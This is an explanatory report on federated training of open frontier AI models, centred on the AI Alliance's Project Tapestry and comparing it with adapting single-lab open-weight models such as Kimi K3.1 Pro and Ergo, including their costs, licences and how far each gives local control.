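# Federated development of open frontier AI models and the aim of local control

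## Shared training, open weights and local control explained

In federated development, several independent organisations train an AI model together, each using its own computers and data. The partners can be universities, national laboratories, companies or government agencies, often in different countries. Several groups now want to use this method to build open frontier models, which are general AI models that are at or near the best capability of their time and that anyone may download. The fullest plan of this kind is Project Tapestry, launched in April 2026 by the AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations.

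Federated development is meant to let institutions that could never pay for a frontier model alone pool their resources and still control their own part. How much control they keep depends on what training does to a model and what the computers doing the training must send each other.

### How training works, and why it happens in one place

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that a program combines with an input to produce an output. DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, has 671 billion of them. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, computer chips process an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and predict each word from the words before it. After each batch of text, the chips adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts about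 235,000 of these steps in DeepSeek v3's pretraining, which covered 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Tuning, also called post-training, turns it into one with a much smaller and better chosen set of examples. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, describe Google using the same two stages even for the small models behind a phone keyboard, training them first on web text and then on text closer to what people type. Tuning costs much less than pretraining, so an institution that holds somebody else's weights can do it alone. The general model is called the base model, and the adapted one is a derivative. Continued pretraining is a middle course that feeds a finished base model more raw text, for instance in a language that was scarce in its original training data.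 But every derivative still starts from the choices made in the original pretraining, such as how much text in each language to include.

Pretraining a large model takes thousands of chips at once. Each processes a slice of the batch, and after every step they must all combine their corrections before any can continue. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second. Cabling inside a data centre is fast enough for this, but internet bandwidth is some 100 to 1,000 times lower, according to Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms*. As an extreme case, Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek v3 in the ordinary way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years, with each exchange of corrections taking about eight days.

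Nobody would train a model this way, and a national laboratory has far better connections than a household. But most of those 5,000 years are spent on exchanges, so the obvious remedy is to exchange less often and let each site train alone for longer in between. Researchers have to test how much this lowers the model's quality.

A large company may split a training run across several of its own sites because one site may not have enough electricity, but it still makes all the decisions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet, which has no central point of control. Federated development as Project Tapestry plans it falls somewhere between the two, because it has many owners, like a community run, but also a coordinator.

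### Three degrees of openness

With closed access, a company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and get answers. Their access lasts only as long as the company and the government it answers to allow it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that it had to switch both models off for everyone. On 30 June, Willison (2026) quoted the company's announcement that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day.

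At an AI Alliance meeting in New York that month, the speaker Kaushik Bhatta cited the suspension as a reason for institutions to own their infrastructure rather than rent it. His argument is fair but limited. A copy of a comparable model's weights and a machine to run it on would have protected a user in June, even if the user had downloaded the weights from a single lab and had not helped to train the model.

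Open weights are model weights that anyone may download. OECD's *AI openness* uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS models of August 2025 as its example. Users can run such a model privately and tune it, and the developer cannot turn it off. However, users often cannot find out what data the model was trained on. Anthony Annunziata, who chairs the AI Alliance, complained at the New York meeting that developers of open-weight models typically hide their training data and how it was prepared.

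The fullest degree of openness adds data and code to the weights. The Open Source Initiative, known for its definition of open-source software, has also published one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To meet it, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

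Some critics think the definition concedes too much by accepting a description of training data in place of the data itself. They want every training document published, because otherwise outsiders cannot fully reproduce or inspect the model. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The standard example is medical records, which the law may let a hospital use for training but forbid it to pass on. The definition therefore lets developers withhold data they cannot legally share, provided they describe it thoroughly, and requires them to share whatever they can.

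This exception matters for federated development because without it, a model trained partly on records that never leave a hospital could not count as open source. The definition is still strict. When volunteers tested it on existing models, Pythia and OLMo, both from nonprofit research groups, passed. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok did not, because components were missing or the legal terms were incompatible. The initiative calls these results a learning exercise, not certificates. People often say "open source" when they mean open weights. In May 2026 the G7 governments put forward a set of principles that includes a more nuanced typology of openness.

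### From phones to institutions

The idea of training a model without collecting the data began with phones. People's messages are excellent material for training a model to predict the next word, but they are private. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed leaving the messages on the phones and sending the model to them, and called this federated learning.

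*Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017) describes an early test in Google's keyboard for Android. When the keyboard suggests a search, the phone stores a note of the context and whether the user tapped the suggestion. Later, while the phone is idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi, it downloads the current model and trains it on those notes. The notes stay on the phone, which sends back only a weight update, the change that training made to the model's weights. A server averages the updates from many phones and sends out the improved model for another round. Xu and Zhang reported that by July 2025, every language model in the keyboard that Google had trained on user data used federated learning and a further privacy technique.

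The averaging gives more say to phones with more data. If phone $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples in a round and ends up with weights $w_k$, the new shared weights are

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

With 300 examples on one phone and 100 on another, the first phone's weights count for three quarters of the result.

Averaging the weights of two different models can produce a model that works badly. McMahan and colleagues showed this by training pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did clearly better on the full set of images than either network alone. This is why every round begins by sending all the phones the same model. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication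 than synchronising after every step. The phones' owners still have to trust the server to some extent, and their updates may carry traces of the data they were computed from.

Hospitals and banks, like phone users, hold useful records they may not hand over. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) therefore widened the definition of federated learning to cover organisations. A phone system may have up to ten billion devices, of which 5 per cent or more drop out in any round. A federation of organisations typically has 2 to 100 members, almost all of them always available.

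Project Tapestry scales this version up. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026), a set of slides by Dean Wampler of IBM and the AI Alliance, describes a plan for one coordinating core and some tens of very large sites, each consisting of one participant's computers and data. The sites' hardware differs, so one with newer chips will finish the same work sooner than another, which rarely happens inside a single data centre. Each site would also train alone for much longer, taking hundreds or thousands of training steps on its own data before sending an update to the core, according to a Project Tapestry reference document (2026). The core would then merge the updates into one set of weights and send the new base model back to the sites.

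That document calls the arrangement "consortium training" and considers federated learning a poor fit because it sees it as a technique for small clients with small models. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, since Avent and colleagues had already included groups of a few dozen reliable organisations in federated learning. The document acknowledges that the algorithm is not what is new. Project Tapestry claims to differ in who takes part, at what scale, and above all in letting members share in governing the model, whereas in federated learning on phones, a phone's owner has no say over the model's design.

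### Four powers that make up local control

Advocates of such projects usually speak of "sovereignty". Wampler glossed the word in New York by saying that it "means that you have agency", which is hard to disagree with and just as hard to check. Local control is easier to examine as four separate powers:

1. Power over data: deciding where the data sit, who may see them and who may train on them.
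2. Power over computers: owning the machines, or at least being sure that nobody else can switch them off.
3. Power over the adapted model: holding the derivative's weights and deciding how it behaves, who uses it and for what.
4. Power over the shared model: having a say in what goes into the base model, how its makers test it, when the next version appears and on what terms.

A health ministry in a small country with its own language might download an open-weight model and tune it on hospital discharge letters, using a modest cluster in its basement. The letters would never leave the building, and the ministry alone would decide which clinics could use the adapted model. So far, the ministry would control both its data and that model.

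Serving two hundred clinics takes more machines than the basement holds, so the ministry rents them from a foreign cloud company and no longer has power over computers. If the company ends the contract, the clinics lose the service that day, although the ministry still has the weights on a disk and can start again elsewhere. The ministry also has slightly less power over data, because whatever a doctor types into the system passes through the company's machines. It never had any power over the shared model. The lab that made the model may include less of the country's language in the next version, or publish no next version at all, and the ministry will get no earlier notice than anyone else.

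Suppose the ministry then buys enough machines of its own and joins a federation of forty members with equal votes. It controls its own computers but has only one vote in forty on the shared model. The other members may still vote to spend the next training run on programming and mathematics. If that happens often enough, the ministry may want to leave. It can take the model with it if it holds the weights under a licence that outlasts its membership.

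The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), the project's launch page, describes three "layers of sovereignty". The national layer covers a site's data and infrastructure, the cultural layer lets a participant tune derivatives to its own values, and the industrial layer lets it build derivatives for fields such as medicine or law. Together they cover the first three powers but not the fourth. The AI Alliance addresses the fourth separately, through a planned board of representatives from major contributing organisations, and a board seat is a different kind of guarantee from software that keeps records on site. The Eclipse Foundation's *Sovereign AI Foundation*, a collaboration around open-source AI, divides the subject differently and includes the freedom to change suppliers without rebuilding everything. It too warns that access to weights does not guarantee sovereignty by itself.

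### Three ways to get a model

An institution that wants a strong model under its own control can adapt a single-lab open release, which is an open-weight model whose data, design and timing one organisation decided. It can join a commercial training network, in which a company coordinates a training run over the internet and outsiders contribute computers. Or it can join a consortium such as Project Tapestry, whose members would improve a shared base model from their own sites and each build derivatives they control.

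"Commercial" covers two things here. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research run training networks as their business. Companies also sponsor or staff nonprofit consortia. For example, the AI Alliance houses Project Tapestry in a nonprofit research organisation, but Annunziata, the Alliance's chairman, works for IBM, and Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect, is chief executive of the company Aitomatic.

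## Project Tapestry's case for a jointly trained base model

Joining a consortium takes far more effort than downloading a finished model. An institution has to find chips, prepare data, reach agreement with foreign partners and then wait for a shared model that may disappoint. Project Tapestry's backers therefore need to explain what a downloaded model lacks. Four people have made most of the public case. One is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who became the AI Alliance's chief science advisor in April 2026. The others are Nguyen, Annunziata and Wampler, who co-leads the architecture work.

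### Why a download might not be enough

The AI Alliance quotes LeCun's complaint about who makes the decisions: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." By the time a lab releases a model's weights, it has already chosen the training data, the design and the tests the model has to pass. Outsiders can modify the model afterwards but have no say in those choices.

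In the launch announcement from the AI Alliance, LeCun also argued more broadly that AI is becoming common infrastructure and that a handful of private entities should not control it. At a workshop in Paris in May, he added that infrastructure tends to become open over time, according to the AI Alliance's (2026) report on the event. That generalisation is doubtful, because a few companies own most of the world's cloud computing even though the internet's protocols and much of its server software are open. Even if LeCun is right, a lab can make a model open by training it alone and giving it away, so only his complaint about taking part favours training together.

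Nguyen's argument is about performance. He told the Paris workshop that institutions have two unattractive options: depend on a closed model from a leading lab, or build their own that is too weak for many people to adopt. The Alliance puts it more bluntly: "There is no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance." For example, a health ministry that owns its model outright may gain little from it if doctors keep using a foreign chatbot on their phones.

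This is the weakest step, at least as the Alliance words it. AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* reports evidence from two speakers at the Alliance's own New York meeting in June that casts doubt on it. Ambrish Rawat of IBM Research is building an index of how well AI serves people the industry has neglected. Developers in India and across Africa ranked cost-effectiveness, usability and trust as the index's most important dimensions. Alexandra Machado of the software company Red Hat described an energy company with 7,000 AI pilot projects and a bank with 10,000, almost none of which had reached production. She blamed cost, explainability and sovereignty. Users may still reject a bad model, but neither speaker named a lack of frontier capability as the main obstacle.

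On the project's technical website, the AI Alliance makes the more modest and more plausible claim that people will reject a model that handles their own language, laws or field of work badly. But a model well short of the frontier could handle these well enough, perhaps after one institution had tuned it alone.

Nguyen said at the launch that national and sector-specific projects face steep barriers in compute, data access, funding and specialised talent. Project Tapestry (2026) estimates in its reference document that only organisations with budgets above $200 million can take part in centralised frontier training. LeCun concluded in Paris that no single lab can, or should, train the world's foundation models alone. Several labs do train frontier models, so "can" is too strong if it means that none is able to, but most countries have no institution that could. On the cost problem, Annunziata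 replied that the organisations in the room already had significant data, computers, money and experience between them, and that the hard part was designing a way to work together. The Alliance's report gives no total for these resources.

The last step concerns data. Annunziata said in New York that AI developers use only a very small fraction of the world's resources, "especially data". The Alliance supports this with an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of text, which developers could exhaust between roughly 2026 and 2032. This stock is about twenty times what DeepSeek v3 trained on. Industrial records, scientific databases and national archives are mostly outside it, and their owners often cannot hand them over. Wampler pointed out that some data cannot legally cross a border, so training has to happen where the data is.

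Public text also overrepresents English. Kaushik Bhatta told the New York meeting that about 5 per cent of people speak English as a first language, while about half of all web text is in English. Pedro Ortiz Suarez of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages for researchers and AI developers, put the English share nearer 40 per cent. The nonprofit has found a way to reduce the imbalance without joint training. In a pilot, the African language-research community Masakhane suggested starting addresses for Common Crawl's software to explore, and the software found more than 28 million new pages. However, it could only find pages that were already public.

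Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for using private data without copying it, agreed in New York that the world has plenty of data left. He put the total at about 180 zettabytes, counting data of every kind, but advised against training on it. He proposed instead that a model query the owner's collection when somebody asks a question, with the owner controlling what comes back. OpenMined is building such a system for 70 news organisations in Indonesia. This looks better than joint training for a newspaper archive, because the owner can withdraw an article at any time. It would help less with a language the model barely handles, because a few retrieved passages cannot replace learning the language. The data argument for joint training is therefore strongest for languages and for skills that take many examples to learn.

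The technical website connects these steps by calling sovereignty "the performance strategy, not a trade-off against it". On this argument, owners who keep control will contribute data they would otherwise withhold, the data will make the shared model better, and more people will use it. The argument is coherent, but it holds only if the extra data improves a general model enough to make up for the difficulties of training across many sites. Project Tapestry's model must also be competitive, because if people ignore local models that lag behind, they will ignore a consortium's model that lags behind too. The Alliance has accepted that requirement in its stated goals, which include a model system "more performant than any other".

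### From New Delhi to the first milestone

LeCun presented the idea at an evening event that the AI Alliance held around the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) is an eyewitness account of the talk. Each country would contribute a large body of its own data, which need not be public, and federated learning would combine the results into a "united language model". LeCun called this the only fair way to train open language models. He also told the audience why he considers large language models an evolutionary dead end.

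Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, liked the idea of a cooperative more than the choice to build a language model. He thought open frontier language models might be a lost cause in the short term and suggested trying the plan on satellite images first. Several space agencies already publish their images, and many countries have sharper images of their own territory that they could add.

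OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2026 India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a similar design, proposed in a working paper from an expert group connected with the summit. Its principle was "Visit, Don't Move". AI companies would send model weights to secure, locally controlled computing facilities, train them there on national data and take away only the updates. The data would stay in place, as in Project Tapestry, but the companies would still develop the model.

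The Alliance launched Project Tapestry on 8 April, with LeCun as its scientific figurehead, and held the planning workshop in Paris on 7 and 8 May at the French headquarters of the Vietnamese company FPT Software. The Alliance counted roughly 30 participants and Common Crawl (2026) about 50. The Alliance's list has 46 names, including people who joined online, so the two may have counted different things. Participants included staff from publicly backed model projects in Switzerland, India and Singapore, from the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD, and from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

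At the Paris meeting, Antoine Bosselut, who works on the Swiss open model Apertus, warned that a coalition needs a clear reason to exist beyond producing another model. He urged it to manage expectations and to build data and evaluation systems that would last for a second and third model. Annunziata closed the meeting by dividing the work between two groups. One would choose a starting model and run experiments, and the other would work out governance, fundraising and legal structure.

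On 19 June the AI Alliance (2026) announced that BharatGen, India's publicly funded AI programme, would anchor the country's role and co-lead the work on distributed training. In the same announcement, Nguyen said that Vietnam's National Innovation Center and FPT Corporation were also involved. Vietnam wants to contribute data and expertise and to get models that fit its culture and industries. Four days later LeCun gave a keynote at United Nations headquarters in New York, which Richardson (2026) covered in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. Common Crawl announced on 27 July that it had joined the project. Two days later, the AI Alliance presented a new industry association that can raise money for it.

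The consortium completed its first milestone, Milestone Zero, on 1 September. Four sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights while their training data stayed in place. BharatGen and Monash University in Australia took part, and the Alliance lists the other two sites as Sydney and Virginia. The Alliance describes the outcome as preliminary.

Project Tapestry's consortium is much smaller than the AI Alliance, which has 200-odd member organisations. In the autumn the Alliance listed five participants: BharatGen, Monash, Stony Brook University in New York, Nguyen's company Aitomatic, and Flower Labs, which makes software for federated learning. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, were joining for the next stage. This is a respectable group for research, but only BharatGen is a national AI programme, and the plan is to include dozens of them.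 The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UNGA Week* (2026) repeats a 30 September announcement of expanded collaborations with Vietnam and India.

Milestone One was to run from September to November 2026. Its first task is to move from two sites training together to many, and to work out how often they should merge when some have much faster computers than others. One group is studying why cultural tuning changed a model's answers to surveys more than its behaviour, and another is turning draft rules on data into a framework that partners can sign. As of 5 November, the AI Alliance had published no results from this work on its blog. Its post of that date presents a design by BharatGen, IBM and the company NxtGen for Indian AI systems.

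### How one cycle of "N+1" training works

Nguyen calls the design "N+1". The 1 is the shared base model and the N are the derivatives, so a consortium of thirty institutions with one derivative each would have thirty-one models. Wampler's slides apply the same label to the computers, with one core and N sites. The project's documents describe a cycle that repeats for as long as the consortium goes on improving the base:

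1. The core sends every site the current base model, so that all of them start from the same weights.
2. Each site continues pretraining the whole model on its own data, without waiting for the others after each step.
3. The site subtracts the weights it received from the weights it now has and returns the difference as its weight update. This contains one number for every weight. For a model the size of DeepSeek v3, at two bytes a number and without compression, it would come to about 1.3 terabytes.
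4. Reviewers decide whether to accept the update. Wampler wants to borrow from open-source software, where trusted maintainers examine a proposed change before it goes in.
5. The core merges the accepted updates into the base.
6. The core sends the new base to all the sites, and the next round starts.
7. Each participant tunes its own copy for its language, laws or industry, tests it for safety and puts it to use. It does not have to send any of this work back.

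The merge is easy to write down in its simplest form. If $w$ is the base that the core sent out, $w_k$ the weights that site $k$ ended with, and $a_k$ the influence that the consortium gives that site, the new base is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_k a_k\,(w_k - w)$$

When the influences add up to one and are proportional to the amount of data at each site, this gives the same result as the averaging Google used for phones. Wampler told the Paris workshop that simple averaging would not be enough. The project's prototype rejects updates below a quality threshold and caps each participant's influence.

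Suppose three sites hold 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the training text. Plain averaging would give the largest site 70 per cent of the influence. If its influence were capped at 40 per cent, the other two would have 40 and 20 per cent, assuming they split the rest in proportion to their data. No site could then dominate, but the consortium would make less use of its largest source of text, and the two smaller sites would each count for twice their share. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whose text is better, which a fixed cap does not take into account. Project Tapestry's *Base Model Training Work Group* still lists the weighting of contributions as an open question, along with how often sites should send updates and who decides this.

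A model update is harder to review than a software change because nobody can read a trillion bytes of small adjustments line by line. Reviewers would have to apply the update to a copy of the base model and test it, which takes computing time and catches only the problems they think to test for. Wampler also wants a versioned history that would let the consortium roll back a single bad update. That works well soon after a merge, but six rounds later every site has trained on top of the bad update, and subtracting it will not remove its effect on later updates. The consortium might have to return to an old version and repeat the training since then.

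In Paris, Hector Liu of the K2 model project in the United Arab Emirates raised the related problem that a government may later want to remove the influence of a particular collection of texts from the model. Developers can try this only if they have kept records linking each saved version of the model to the data used to train it. With forty sites, each site would have to keep such records, including for data that the other sites may never see.

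To benefit from version 2 of the base model, a ministry that tuned version 1 has to repeat the tuning or find a way to carry its changes across. This problem, listed as portability, is one of the responsibilities of Project Tapestry's *Sovereign Alignment Work Group*.

The first base model will also come from outside. The base-training group plans to adopt an existing open-weight model, improve it through the cycle, and switch to the consortium's own base models once it has enough computers, data and experience. This is sensible because pretraining from scratch is the most expensive part, and a young consortium could easily fail at it. But the early versions will inherit the choices LeCun objects to, including another developer's mix of languages, so the group wants a starting model that it can replace later. Until it does, the institutions in Project Tapestry will be jointly adapting one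 lab's open release.

### Four ways to contribute data

Institutions differ in what they may do with their data, so the Paris workshop considered four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where training on the data happens | What other participants receive |
|---|---|---|
| Open data that anyone may copy | Anywhere | The data and a better base model |
| Data the consortium may train on but not redistribute | At the core | A better base model |
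| Data that stay on the owner's computers | At the owner's site | A weight update, merged into the base |
| Data for the owner's derivative only | At the owner's site | Nothing |

A national library might use all four, deciding separately for each collection. It could publish its out-of-copyright books, let the core train on newspapers under a restrictive licence, keep recent legal deposits at its own site for local training, and use readers' enquiries only to tune a private assistant.

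The arrangements protect the owner to very different degrees. Under the restricted licence, the data leave the owner's site and the owner relies on the consortium to keep its promise. The AI Alliance describes this option on the project's page, where partners may contribute data "privately to the core training corpus". It also promises there that "raw corpora are never shipped", and on the launch page that no raw training data leaves the local site. These promises fit data that stay on site but not data contributed to the core corpus. Wampler's slides are clearer because they describe both local and shared data sets.

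Under the most private arrangement, an owner's data are used only for a derivative and do not improve the shared model. The owner could do the same with any open-weight model from the internet. The consortium's promised data advantage therefore has to come from the other three arrangements. If most hospitals and ministries chose the private one, the base model would gain little from them.

At this stage the Alliance asks potential contributors to first describe their data, including its origin, ownership, licence terms, any personal information it contains, which country's law applies and whether the consortium may use it for pretraining, tuning or testing. In return it offers recognition, access to improved base models, the right to build derivatives and some input into governance. Common Crawl expects that managing data "responsibly and politely" will be a big challenge for the project.

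### What the public code does

Project Tapestry publishes its code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to reuse it, even commercially. According to its *Tapestry Repo Guide*, the only part of the training system that existed in the May 2026 version was a small prototype. By June, the project's introduction to the code offered a demonstration that visitors can start with a single command.

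Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* describes five components. A coordinator holds the shared base model and merges the updates it accepts. A node stands in for a participant, trains on local data and keeps its own model. A contribution policy applies a quality threshold and a cap on influence. A file defines the format of the messages that the node and coordinator exchange. The last component is a tiny language model that they can train quickly.

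The prototype shows that the parts of the design fit together. Raw data stay with the node, each participant ends up with its own model, and the coordinator can reject a poor update. These properties hold because the programmers wrote both sides of the exchange. A real consortium has to cope with a participant who lies about its data or a coordinator who examines updates for secrets. According to the document, the prototype does not provide frontier-scale training, formal privacy, governance fit for real use or a complete system for tuning. The Alliance's launch page called its protections "enforceable at the protocol level, not dependent on policy or goodwill", but as of that summer this was an aim.

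Much of the missing work belongs to a provisional group on security and privacy. Its list includes secure aggregation, which combines encrypted updates so that the coordinator sees only their total, and differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what an update can reveal about any one record. Secure aggregation is hard to reconcile with the review step, because a maintainer cannot easily test, reject or later remove an update that the coordinator cannot see individually. The consortium will have to choose between hiding updates and inspecting them, or find a method that allows some of both. Other provisional groups are to handle data rules, evaluation, deployment, and running computers that differ from site to site.

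### The roadmap to summer 2027

The AI Alliance plans Project Tapestry in stages, each dependent on technical results, partners' commitments, computers, data and money. The first stage consisted of agreements with partners, initial sponsors, demonstrations, a prototype data catalogue and a committee to steer the project's formation. The autumn stage was to produce first versions of a multi-site training platform and a legal framework for data.

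By the end of 2026, the consortium wants to have trained a small model from scratch, built a working system for continued pretraining and produced the first derivatives. It plans for industry and government to start using its models in the first half of 2027, while it attempts larger runs. A frontier-scale effort would follow in summer 2027 or later, if the consortium reaches thresholds for compute, data and capital. The roadmap gives no figures for those thresholds. The consortium would have about six months between the small model and the earliest frontier-scale start to find most of the computers and money.

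## The case for building on one lab's open release

An institution that needs a model this winter cannot wait for Project Tapestry's frontier-scale run in summer 2027 or later. It may not have to, because several labs have already published the weights of very capable models. Anyone can download these weights for free and tune them on private records, and the lab cannot take the copies back. An institution with enough computers then controls its data, its computers and its adapted model, which are three of the four parts of local control. It still lacks the fourth, a say in the shared model, but advocates of this route think a say isn't worth what it would take to get one.

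### Owning the adaptation

The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It is written for "middle powers", countries with strong technology sectors that cannot compete at the frontier. Training a frontier model from scratch takes billions of dollars in computing, scarce engineers and continuous research. A government that tried would almost certainly fall behind within months, having spent money it could have put into data, tools or local companies, and would still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. The institute argues that most of the economic value comes later, when firms and public bodies use the models. It concludes that governments should learn to adapt, test and run models that others have made.

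Ukraine has chosen this route. Oleksandr Bornyakov, its acting minister of digital transformation, writes in the paper's foreword that the government is tuning a national language model from Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Ukraine has substantial resources for this work. More than 23 million people use its government app, Diia, and the state is assembling public data sets from court documents, teaching material and wartime archives. Bornyakov was writing in February 2026, while the tuning was still under way, so his foreword is not evidence of how well the result works. Google had also already chosen the data used to train Gemma, so Ukraine can only adapt the model Google built.

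The tuned weights in an adaptation layer are tied to the base model they came from, but the tuning examples, tests, software and staff who know how to use them can all move to another base. A country that maintains these resources can replace Gemma with something better next year, though it would have to repeat the tuning and safety checks.

The institute's case is strongest against a government training a national model alone, which Project Tapestry's founders also think is a bad idea, and much weaker against sharing the work. A consortium splits the cost, and the institute itself suggests that a national programme could be a coordinated regional initiative. It praises SEA-LION, AI Singapore's project, which has built one of the largest multilingual data sets for South-East Asian languages. The institute also wants countries to have people who could build a model from scratch if they had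 to. Engineers who only tune finished models get little practice at choosing trillions of words of training text or keeping a months-long run going, and a joint training project would give them some.

A further argument for adaptation is that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries. Joshi (2026) draws this conclusion from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Her main example is a supercomputer that the Emirati group G42 and its partners agreed in February to set up in India. Emirati investors will pay for it, the chips will be American, and India's rules will apply, including a requirement to store the data in the country. Joshi recommends such "managed interdependence" as an alternative to relying wholly on the United States or China. She also cites a think tank that tracked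 AI infrastructure projects worldwide and found that Nvidia supplied chips to 52 per cent of them.

Project Tapestry's members would need those chips too, so joint training would remove only one of several dependences. But losing some suppliers does more damage than losing others. If a supplier refuses to serve an institution, the institution loses any service it rents from that supplier, but it can keep using the chips and weights it already holds and goes without only newer ones. In this respect, a downloaded model is much closer to a jointly owned model than to a closed one.

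### What four labs offer in late 2026

The strongest open weights currently come from Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The best evidence of its quality comes from a competitor, Amazon (2026), which published a comparison on nine public tests when it launched its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. K3.1 Pro had the best score of any open-weight model on eight of the tests.

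Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests AI agents on programming tasks at a command line. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro 65.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, 66.4. Amazon measured K3.1 Pro at 63.3, slightly below Moonshot's figure. On a set of scientific tasks, though, Amazon measured K3.1 Pro at 35.7 per cent and Opus 5.5 at 61.2. That gap would be noticeable to a university laboratory but perhaps not to a software company.

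Mistral Large 4, a French model, has a trillion weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, reported that the model can read images as well as text and handles all the official languages of the European Union. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and works only with text. Amazon's download page for it lists only English, which makes it an odd starting point for a ministry that works in Khmer. In Amazon's comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7 per cent on a programming test where K3.1 Pro scored 77.9. The gap was much smaller on a test of general professional work, where Nemotron scored 78.7 and K3.1 Pro 89.0.

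Running models of this size is expensive. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, the smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of Nvidia's current data-centre chips, depending on the chip type. Kimi K3, which Moonshot tuned further to make K3.1 Pro, takes up 1.56 terabytes. A ministry with a modest cluster of its own would have to choose a smaller model or rent machines.

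Companies are looking at open models partly because closed ones can cost even more. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had used up its AI budget for the year in four months. Unlike a closed model, an open one can also be rented from several hosts, so a customer who fell out with one could switch to another and keep the model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers of K3 on one marketplace on the day the weights came out, most charging the same as Moonshot.

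The choice of host still affects control of data. Amazon's cloud offers Ergo in Frankfurt and Zurich only through a system that may send requests to data centres anywhere in the world, so a European hospital that must keep records in the EU would need to run the model elsewhere. Huawei has announced that its chips can run K3.1 Pro, which helps countries that cannot get Nvidia's. But the Tony Blair Institute warns that an open model can lead a country to adopt the chips, cloud and standards sold alongside it. It gives the example of Huawei marketing models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa.

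### What the licences allow

The licences restrict an institution that uses a model itself less than one that hosts it for others. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, change, share and sell the model. A company that sells access to it as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use.

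The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The threshold could also apply to public bodies. A small country would be sensible to buy one large machine and share it among ministries, universities and local firms. If a state-owned company ran that machine and charged for access to K3, it could easily need a foreign lab's consent.

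Amazon sets the same $20 million threshold for companies that host Ergo, again counting the revenue of the whole corporate group. Mistral Large 4 is free to use unless the user wants to sell hosting of it. The open-model agreement that NVIDIA (2026) published in April lets users distribute modified versions and sell what they build, and Nvidia claims no ownership of a model's output.

Amazon also sets rules for how people use Ergo, which apply to adapted versions too. Users may not deliberately bypass the model's safeguards, although altered versions that do so were circulating within a day of its release. Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users when Ergo is used for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. It did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and it does not intend the model for people under 18. A careful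 health ministry would adopt most of these rules anyway, but an education ministry that wanted a tutor for schoolchildren would have to start from another model.

A lab cannot delete copies that other people have already downloaded, but their legal right to keep using them is less certain. The K3 licence has no expiry date and no clause that lets Moonshot end it, but it also lacks the word "irrevocable". This hardly matters for internal use, but a government planning to base a national service on the model for ten years should ask a lawyer whether Moonshot could revoke the licence.

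These labs mostly disclose little about their training data. Moonshot released K3 with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run models at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The K3 licence lists weights, code and documentation among what people may use, but not the training data. Mistral had not yet published its full technical report when it released Large 4. Amazon forbids people to use Ergo to reconstruct its training data. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, which covers the earlier Nova models, Amazon scored zero for disclosing where it licensed data. It had named the New York Times but had not made clear whether there were other sources. Nvidia has been more open and has published several large collections of training text under the Nemotron name.

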